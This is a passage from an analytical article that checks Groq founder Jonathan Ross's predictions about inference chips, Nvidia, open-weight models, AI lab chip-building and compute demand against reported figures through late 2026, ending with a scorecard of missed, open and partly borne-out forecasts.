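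Groq stood to gain if he was right. It sold compute for running open-weight models, and customers have more money for compute when the model is free.

In September 2025, though, Ross told 20VC that OpenAI, then valued at $500 billion, and Anthropic, at $180 billion, were both "highly undervalued". This can be consistent with his earlier view, which ruled out only companies based *purely* on model quality. OpenAI also has a famous product and hundreds of millions of users. Ross thought both companies lacked compute rather than customers, and could nearly double their revenue with twice the compute.

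But that argument about compute is hard to reconcile with models being a commodity. If a farmer runs out of wheat, the customer buys the same wheat from another farmer. If OpenAI's customers could get an equally good model elsewhere, they wouldn't wait for OpenAI to raise its usage limits. So either the models differ in ways customers care about, or switching between them is harder than Ross suggested.

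Investors have so far sided with his September view. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and its first-day closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is almost ten times the figure Ross called too low less than 14 months earlier. The stock fell below its offer price within a week, Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December it was about 45 percent above that price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI announced a valuation of $852 billion after a funding round in March 2026, about 70 percent more than when Ross spoke. Both companies keep their best models closed, so "always" was too strong.

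Open-weight models are winning a different part of the market. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees, who found that American startups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. The market seems to have split, with routine work going to whichever model is cheapest and demanding work going to a few closed models at high prices. Ross's forecast describes the market for routine work well.

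An experiment at Groq shows how a weaker model can beat a stronger one. Ross said in *Jonathan Ross on AI Chips* that engineers wanted to prove that parts of a chip's circuitry were correct. Anthropic's Opus model needed the fewest attempts. Qwen 32B, a smaller open-weight model from China, needed more, but on Groq's fast chips it solved every problem sooner and for less money. Relying on more attempts from a weaker model works when software can check each one, as with proofs and many programming tasks. A company drafting a merger agreement has no such check and would have to pay a lawyer to read every failed attempt.

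The House chairs call the spread of Chinese models a security risk and recommend keeping them out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In 2025, Ross raised the concern that anything a user types into DeepSeek's own service could end up with the Chinese government. Running the model on American computers, which Groq sold as a service, avoids this. He also worried that the developers might train a political bias into the model, which moving it to another country would not remove.

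### Will Nvidia lose its lead?

Ross told Palihapitiya in 2024 that Nvidia would not win the inference market. He said Groq had needed a new chip, network, system, compiler and more to make inference fast, and Nvidia couldn't throw away everything it had and still keep its training customers. He was more modest that August, telling Fortune (2024) that Nvidia might not even notice how much of the market Groq took. In February 2025, 20VC listed "Why NVIDIA Loses Inference" among the topics of its interview with him.

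Nvidia licensed Groq's technology instead of designing its own, and now sells it alongside GPUs. Part of Ross's argument looks right, because Nvidia evidently thought it needed a different kind of chip. The analyst Karl Freund told Goldman that Nvidia was hedging, as Meta did when it bought Instagram to stop it from becoming a competitor. But Ross's forecast that Nvidia would lose looks wrong, because he assumed Nvidia would have to rebuild everything itself, when it could afford to buy what it lacked.

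Groq also had a considerable weakness, which Ross left out of his 2024 claims about its chips but conceded at GTC in 2026. He said that customers had always wanted to adopt the chips but couldn't, because Groq lacked throughput and "couldn't run anything large". Adding GPUs fixed this.

By September 2025 his forecast had changed. He told 20VC that within five years Nvidia would still earn more than half of the revenue from AI chips but sell only a minority of the chips (quoted by Founderboat). If Nvidia sold 40 percent of the chips and took 60 percent of the revenue, its average chip would cost 2.25 times as much as the average competing chip.

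This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia losing the inference business. Ross had also predicted that inference would grow to at least 90 percent of the market. Even if Nvidia took all of the remaining 10 percent, it would need about 44 percent of inference revenue to reach half of the total. A company with that share would probably be the largest seller of inference chips.

Ross's own move has made the half of the forecast about chip numbers less likely. Groq's design needs many chips for each model, and Nvidia can now count those chips as its own. The forecast is also vague about what counts as a sale. Google makes TPUs mostly for its own data centers, so it is unclear whether they should be included.

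Ross also said he would be surprised if Nvidia weren't worth $10 trillion by September 2030. It was worth about $4.4 trillion when he said this, so the shares would need to gain about 18 percent a year. Huang has also called $10 trillion possible. In March 2026, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia CEO* (2026) put analysts' average price target at $267.54, which would value the company at about $6.5 trillion. At that price, Nvidia would be ahead of the pace Ross's forecast requires, but the target is also a forecast.

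### Why would an AI lab build its own chips?

Ross predicted in the same interview that OpenAI and Anthropic would build their own chips, mainly to get "control over your own destiny". Nvidia decides which customers receive its scarce chips, and a customer with an alternative can negotiate better terms. He had seen this at Google, which once built 10,000 servers with AMD processors. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips*, Google knew Intel would win the contract anyway and wanted a better price.

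By this logic, even a mediocre chip can pay for itself. If a lab spends $50 billion on GPUs and a credible alternative gets it a 10 percent discount, it saves $5 billion, which could cover the cost of developing the chip. Ross acknowledged that such projects often fail, and Tesla's cancellation of its Dojo chip came up as an example. By July 2026, when he was working for Nvidia, he thought GPUs had overtaken even the TPU, his own creation, because a whole industry supports them (*Leaving Google, Founding Groq & Building the Future of AI*).

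Two weeks after the 20VC interview, OpenAI and the chip designer Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of chips designed by OpenAI, starting in the second half of 2026. This supports Ross's forecast, but newspapers had reported the plan before he spoke. Also in October, Anthropic announced that it would use up to a million of Google's TPUs. A lab can get much of the control Ross describes by buying from several suppliers, without designing its own chip.

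### Cutting costs or raising revenue

At GTC in March 2026, Ross divided businesses that use AI into those focused on "value preservation", which use it to reduce costs, and those focused on "value creation", which use it to increase revenue. He clearly prefers the second kind and expects them to compete on speed. Many software companies release a new version once a week, and he asked what would happen if they could release one every day or every hour. At Groq, a customer once asked for a feature during a meeting, and an engineer using a coding agent finished it less than an hour after the meeting ended.

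He expects businesses to pay heavily for faster AI. Energy from oil, he said, costs about seven times as much as the same energy from coal, but people pay for it because coal can't power a plane. AI companies already sell faster versions of their models, and he believes the price rises more steeply than the speed. Some engineers were using $10,000 worth of tokens a month, and he thought the best engineers would soon use millions of dollars' worth a year.

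Ross says that a programmer who waits five minutes for a result instead of ten can try twice as many ideas in a day. That is true only if the programmer does nothing except wait. If reading and testing each result takes another 20 minutes, each cycle drops from 30 minutes to 25, so the programmer can try 20 percent more ideas. Faster chips matter more as AI takes over the checking too, or when a customer is waiting for a voice agent to reply on the phone.

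Speed also gives a company an advantage only over slower rivals. If two rivals both pay for the fastest tokens, neither gets ahead, though their customers may get better products. Only the company selling the tokens, or the chips that produce them, is sure to win.

Ross's best example of value creation is the Nvidia deal. Madra, Groq's president, wanted to try combining LPUs with GPUs. Ross at first objected because his engineers had paying customers to serve, but he let a small group try, and the result led to a deal far larger than Groq's revenue targets. He said that with the AI of 2026, Groq would have run the experiment without hesitation. The deal shows how valuable one small experiment can be, but we only hear about this one because it worked.

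Evidence on which use of AI pays better is mixed. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), from MIT's Project NANDA, found that companies put about half of their generative-AI budgets into sales and marketing but often got better returns from automating back-office work, largely because they spent less on outside contractors. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2025* supports Ross somewhat more, finding that 80 percent of respondents' companies wanted efficiency from AI and that those getting the most value often aimed for growth or innovation as well. Both reports rely heavily on what companies say about themselves, and a company that is already doing well has more money for ambitious projects.

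A business can also cut costs and raise revenue at the same time. During the GTC talk, Senra brought up Andrew Carnegie, who invested heavily in new technology and believed that the savings compound. Carnegie raised his revenue by using his lower costs to undercut other steelmakers and take their customers.

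## Which of his near-term predictions have been tested?

Ross's most precise predictions were about Groq itself, and he missed nearly all of them. His forecasts about the wider market have done better, though most have a distant deadline or none.

### Half of the world's inference compute

In his talk with Palihapitiya, which LongPort (2024) reported on 18 April 2024, Ross said Groq would deploy 100,000 LPUs by the end of 2024 and 1.5 million by the end of 2025. The 1.5 million LPUs would give Groq "probably about 50% of the inference compute in the world", according to the transcript of *Conversation with Groq CEO Jonathan Ross*.

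Axios' *AI chip startup Groq grabs the spotlight* (2024) reported that Groq had about 4,500 chips running at the time, so it needed more than 300 times as many to reach 1.5 million in under two years. Ross said that Groq's deals so far covered a little over 10 percent of the 1.5 million.

Groq reportedly had roughly 40,000 LPUs at the end of 2024. That was almost nine times as many as in March, but only 40 percent of the target. Groq had already extended its deadline in August, when it announced that it would deploy over 108,000 by the end of March 2025.

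Ross kept raising the later target. In late 2023 he promised 1 million LPUs within 24 months, according to The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips*. In July 2024 he told VentureBeat that Groq would deploy 1.7 million and aimed to take half of the global inference market by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2025 he said Groq intended to get "close to 2 million this year" and that Nvidia was trying to make two to three million. Both of his interviewers in Futurum Group's *The View from Davos with Groq's Jonathan Ross* owned shares in Groq.

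The number of chips Groq was running in 2025 is best estimated from its capacity. Ross had promised at least 25 million tokens per second by the end of March, according to Middle East AI News' *Groq opens EMEA's largest AI compute centre in Saudi Arabia*. If the 108,000 chips due on the same date were supposed to supply that, each would contribute about 230 tokens per second. Converge Digest reported that the whole network served just over 20 million tokens per second in July 2025, which would take about 86,000 chips at that rate.

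Groq added more chips after July, but probably not enough to reach the target of 1.5 million. It had 13 data centers in June 2026. Its Saudi site, which it called the largest of its kind, was due to start with 19,000 LPUs, according to The Decoder's *Oil giant builds world's largest AI inference center in Saudi Arabia*. If all 13 sites were that big, Groq would have had about 250,000 chips, or a sixth of the target. An LPU draws 185 watts on average, according to a Groq product brief (2024), so 1.5 million of them would need about 280 megawatts before cooling. But in June 2026 Groq expected to scale toward only 200 megawatts by the end of 2027.

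Even with all 1.5 million chips, Groq would have had far less than half the world's inference compute. World AI compute passed 15 million "H100 equivalents" by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). This unit compares chips with the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023, by their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Groq's LPU can do 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second and an H100 about 1,980 trillion, so 1.5 million LPUs equal roughly 570,000 H100s. That is less than 4 percent of the world's AI compute, or under 8 percent of its inference compute if half of all compute was used for inference.

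Ross compared Groq's projected 1.5 million chips with the 500,000 H100s that he said Nvidia had deployed in 2023. He seems not to have accounted for Nvidia's growth. In the last three months of 2025 alone, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100 equivalents, according to Voronoi.

He did better with a prediction from late 2023, when he told The Next Platform that within twelve months Groq would deploy capacity equivalent to all of OpenAI's tokens per second. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2024 that it was generating about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 1.5 million tokens per second. Groq's network could produce about 10 million tokens per second by the spring of 2025. So Ross was probably right, give or take a few months, though Groq's figure was for what its chips could produce rather than what customers used, and the models it ran were mostly smaller than OpenAI's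 best.

### Why counting LPUs against GPUs misleads

Ross also told Palihapitiya's audience that 100,000 LPUs would bring Groq close to Meta, which expected to have the equivalent of 650,000 H100s. He said LPUs outperform H100s in throughput and speed. But a single LPU has too little memory to run a large model.

The first LPU holds 230 megabytes, a figure that ALCF, the computing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, also gives for the chips it runs. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, about 350 times as much. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte each:

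- On H100s: 70 ÷ 80 = 0.9, so the model fits on one chip.
- On LPUs: 70,000 ÷ 230 = 304, so the model needs at least 304 chips.

Groq used 576 LPUs for this model and compared them with a single server of eight H100s, a ratio of 72 LPUs to each GPU.

Comparing memory size alone understates the LPU's performance, since it reads its memory far faster. Groq claimed that its cluster was ten times as fast as the Nvidia server. If the cluster did the work of ten such servers, 576 LPUs would replace 80 GPUs, or about seven for one, and 100,000 LPUs would equal about 14,000 H100s, which is 2 percent of Meta's number. Even this estimate favors Groq, because a GPU server that answers each user slowly can still answer many users at once.

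The Next Platform also doubted Groq's claim to produce tokens at a tenth of the cost, at least if that cost included buying the hardware. An eight-GPU server cost more than $400,000, so to charge a tenth of that, Groq would have to sell 576 LPUs for about $69 each, including the chassis and networking.

The newer chip that Nvidia sells has the same limitation. Nvidia puts 500 megabytes of memory on each Groq 3 LPU and 256 LPUs in a rack, or 128 gigabytes per rack. A single Nvidia Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, according to The Cryptonomist (2026), though the LPU reads its memory almost seven times as fast. More Than Moore, in *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes*, asked how many chips a model with a trillion parameters would need. At one byte per parameter, it would need about 2,000 LPUs, or eight racks.

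Nvidia's solution is to split each layer of the model between the two chips. Ross explained in *Jonathan Ross on AI Chips* that the GPUs handle attention, the step in which a model looks back over the text so far, while the LPUs do the large multiplications that follow. The memory of a long conversation can therefore stay on the GPUs. A model with 40 layers needs about 40 round trips between the chips for each step of its output, so the connection between them must be very fast.

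The 1.5 million LPUs that Ross predicted may still be built, but they would arrive a year late and belong to Nvidia's customers. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* (2026) cites an estimate that the manufacturer Foxconn will deliver 6,000 LPU racks in 2026, which would contain 1.54 million LPUs.

### Revenue and "nearly unlimited" compute

Sacra's *Groq* estimates that Groq earned $90 million in revenue in 2024. Around the time of its Saudi deal in early 2025, Groq projected more than $2 billion for the year. By the end of July it had cut this to about $500 million, according to TrendForce's *Groq Cuts 2025 Revenue Projection by USD 1.5B* (2025), which credits the story to The Information. A Groq spokesperson said that a lack of data center capacity had pushed some revenue into 2026, but Techzine's *Groq aims to raise $600 million in new investment round* reports that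 the chief operating officer said there may have been a misunderstanding.

Even the lower projection was much too high. Sacra estimates that Groq's annual revenue was about $100 million around the time of the Nvidia deal, a fifth of the revised projection and a twentieth of the original. Investor documents also showed that the cloud business lost money in 2025, with more than $40 million in revenue and more than $64 million in expenses.

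The spokesperson's explanation is plausible, since a design that needs hundreds of chips per model also needs a lot of floor space and power. But two months later Ross boasted to 20VC that Groq could produce "nearly unlimited quantities" of compute, which seems odd given that explanation. His reason was that LPUs don't use high-bandwidth memory, the scarce component in GPUs. According to the summary in *OpenAI and Anthropic Will Build Their Own Chips*, Ross said the memory shortage limited Nvidia to 5.5 million GPUs a year when it could otherwise have made 50 million.

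"Nearly unlimited" may be a fair description of how many chips Groq could manufacture, but it was wrong about what Groq could sell in September 2025, because customers can't use a chip until it has a building and a power supply. Ross had confused the two before. At Davos he said that Groq had lacked capacity, and a few minutes later that it was "not capacity constrained" because it didn't use this memory. By March 2026 he admitted that Groq had lacked throughput.

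Groq is also behind on his last expansion forecast. Late in 2025 he said Groq had opened a dozen data centers that year and would open more than 12 new ones in 2026, according to Bisnow's *AI Startup Groq Plans Big Expansion Of Data Center Footprint* (2025). By June 2026 it had 13 in total. Ross was no longer in charge by then, and his successor, Edwards, had left in April. In August Groq became an official Nvidia cloud partner, and Nvidia now supplies it with the newest version of the technology Groq invented.

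### Inference's share of the market

In 2024, Palihapitiya asked Ross to suppose that training made up 95 percent of the AI chip market and to say how the market would look in four or five years. Ross replied that inference was already 40 percent of Nvidia's business and would end up at 90 to 95 percent. He gave no date himself, but the period in the question sets the deadline at 2028 or 2029.

He seems to be roughly on course. In late 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte estimated that inference had grown from a third of AI compute in 2023 to half in 2025, and predicted it would reach two-thirds in 2026. That would double the ratio of inference to training in a year, from 1:1 to 2:1. If the ratio kept doubling every year, it would reach 8:1 in 2028 and 16:1 in 2029, making inference 89 and then 94 percent of AI compute.

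There is no particular reason for the ratio to keep doubling, however, and training and inference are getting harder to tell apart. AI labs now do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts. Generating these attempts is technically inference, but the lab does it to train a model, and no customer pays for the tokens. Whether Ross turns out to be right could depend on whether analysts count the attempts as training or inference.

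### Is demand for compute endless?

Ross forecasts "endless demand for compute" because he believes there will always be unsolved problems, such as cancer and aging, as he explained in *An endless demand for compute*. Events could prove this forecast wrong but never fully confirm it.

AI spending has so far risen, as Ross predicted. Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Meta together spent a little under $300 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, most of it for AI. In early 2026, they said they planned to spend about $500 billion that year. Microsoft has spent on a similar scale, but these totals exclude it because its financial year ends in June. The research group Epoch AI says that capital spending on AI across the industry is approaching $1 trillion a year.

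These figures show how much demand the companies expect, and those expectations may be wrong. Telecom companies laid far too much fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s because they had similar expectations of the internet. Idle chips and falling rents would be the first signs of a glut, but in 2026 even old GPUs were rising in price. Ross thought in February 2025 that most of the money going into data centers would be lost, according to the agenda 20VC published. He could be right about both the demand and the losses, since people can want endless compute without paying enough to cover what the builders spent.

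Ross also set a more measurable goal on his Bluesky profile, *Jonathan Ross*, where he wrote that he was "On a Mission to Double the World's AI Compute by 2027". The world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026. Groq's plan for the end of 2027 would add up to about 2 percent of that.

### Would twice the compute double OpenAI's revenue?

In September 2025 Ross said he would wager that if OpenAI had twice as much inference compute, its revenue would "almost double" within a month, as Founderboat quotes him. Nobody could settle the bet, because nobody can double OpenAI's compute overnight. The nearest evidence is a set of annual figures that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, published in January 2026:

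| | Compute | Annualized revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | about 1.9 GW | over $20 billion | about $10.5 billion |

OpenAI's revenue and compute rose at almost the same rate, as Ross would expect. But OpenAI also orders more compute when it expects more customers, so growing demand could also explain the table. The compute figures also include training, and OpenAI released much better models over those two years.

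The evidence from autumn 2026 points the other way. Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. If its inference compute grew over those months, the extra capacity did not bring in much extra revenue. But OpenAI does not publish its compute by month, and Anthropic and Google could have used their strong new models to win customers who would otherwise have used the extra capacity.

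Groq's own expansion came closer to a real test. In mid-2025 it doubled its capacity from 10 million to 20 million tokens per second in six weeks, while its customer numbers were growing by 20 to 30 percent a month, according to RAISE Summit's *Groq's CEO*. At that rate, its customer base grew by 31 to 48 percent in those six weeks. Existing customers may also have bought more, and more people were hitting usage limits at OpenAI than at Groq. Still, Groq said it was turning customers away for lack of capacity, and it cut its revenue projection that summer.

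### Millions of dollars' worth of tokens per engineer

At GTC, Ross forecast that engineers would use millions of dollars' worth of tokens a year, but he gave no date beyond saying that it "probably won't be long". In November, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, five times the yearly total at $10,000 a month, which Ross had called the high end eight months earlier. Reaching $2 million would take a little over three times the median researcher's use, and a few of OpenAI's heaviest users may already use that much.

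OpenAI is far from typical, though. It makes the tokens itself, so they cost it less than the list price, and its researchers get early access to the best models. Anthropic's 2025 documentation for its coding tool, Claude Code, put the average cost at $6 per developer per day, or about $1,500 a year, with 90 percent of users below $12 a day. Coding agents do far more work now, so the average has surely risen, but it would have to be 400 times the 2025 figure to match the figure for OpenAI's researchers. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips, said in March 2026 that an engineer earning $500,000 should use at least $250,000 worth of tokens a year, which is still well short of the millions Ross predicted.

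Ross defended the figure by saying that airlines trust pilots with planes worth hundreds of millions of dollars. But an airline still has the plane after the flight, whereas tokens get used up, so jet fuel would be a better comparison. Airlines watch their fuel bills closely.

| Status in December 2026 | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by the end of 2025 | 100,000 LPUs | End of 2024 | About 40,000 |
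| Missed by the end of 2025 | 25 million tokens per second | March 2025 | Just over 20 million in July |
| Missed by the end of 2025 | 1.5 million LPUs | End of 2025 | Probably under 250,000 |
| Missed by the end of 2025 | Half of the world's inference compute | End of 2025 | Around 1 percent at most |
| Missed by the end of 2025 | Over $2 billion in Groq revenue | 2025 | About $100 million |
| Untested, with mixed evidence from 2026 | Twice the inference compute nearly doubles OpenAI's revenue | One month | Nobody doubled the compute |
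| Partly borne out in 2026 | Engineers use millions of dollars of tokens a year | "Won't be long" | About $600,000 at OpenAI, far less elsewhere |
| Open, behind schedule | More than 12 new Groq data centers | End of 2026 | 13 in total by June |
| Open, very unlikely | Groq doubles the world's AI compute | 2027 | Plans equal about 2 percent |
| Open, roughly on course | Inference reaches 90–95 percent of the market | 2028–29 | Perhaps two-thirds |
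| Open | Nvidia worth $10 trillion, with a minority of chips sold | September 2030 | Too early to judge |
| Cannot be fully confirmed | Endless demand for compute | None | Spending still rising fast |
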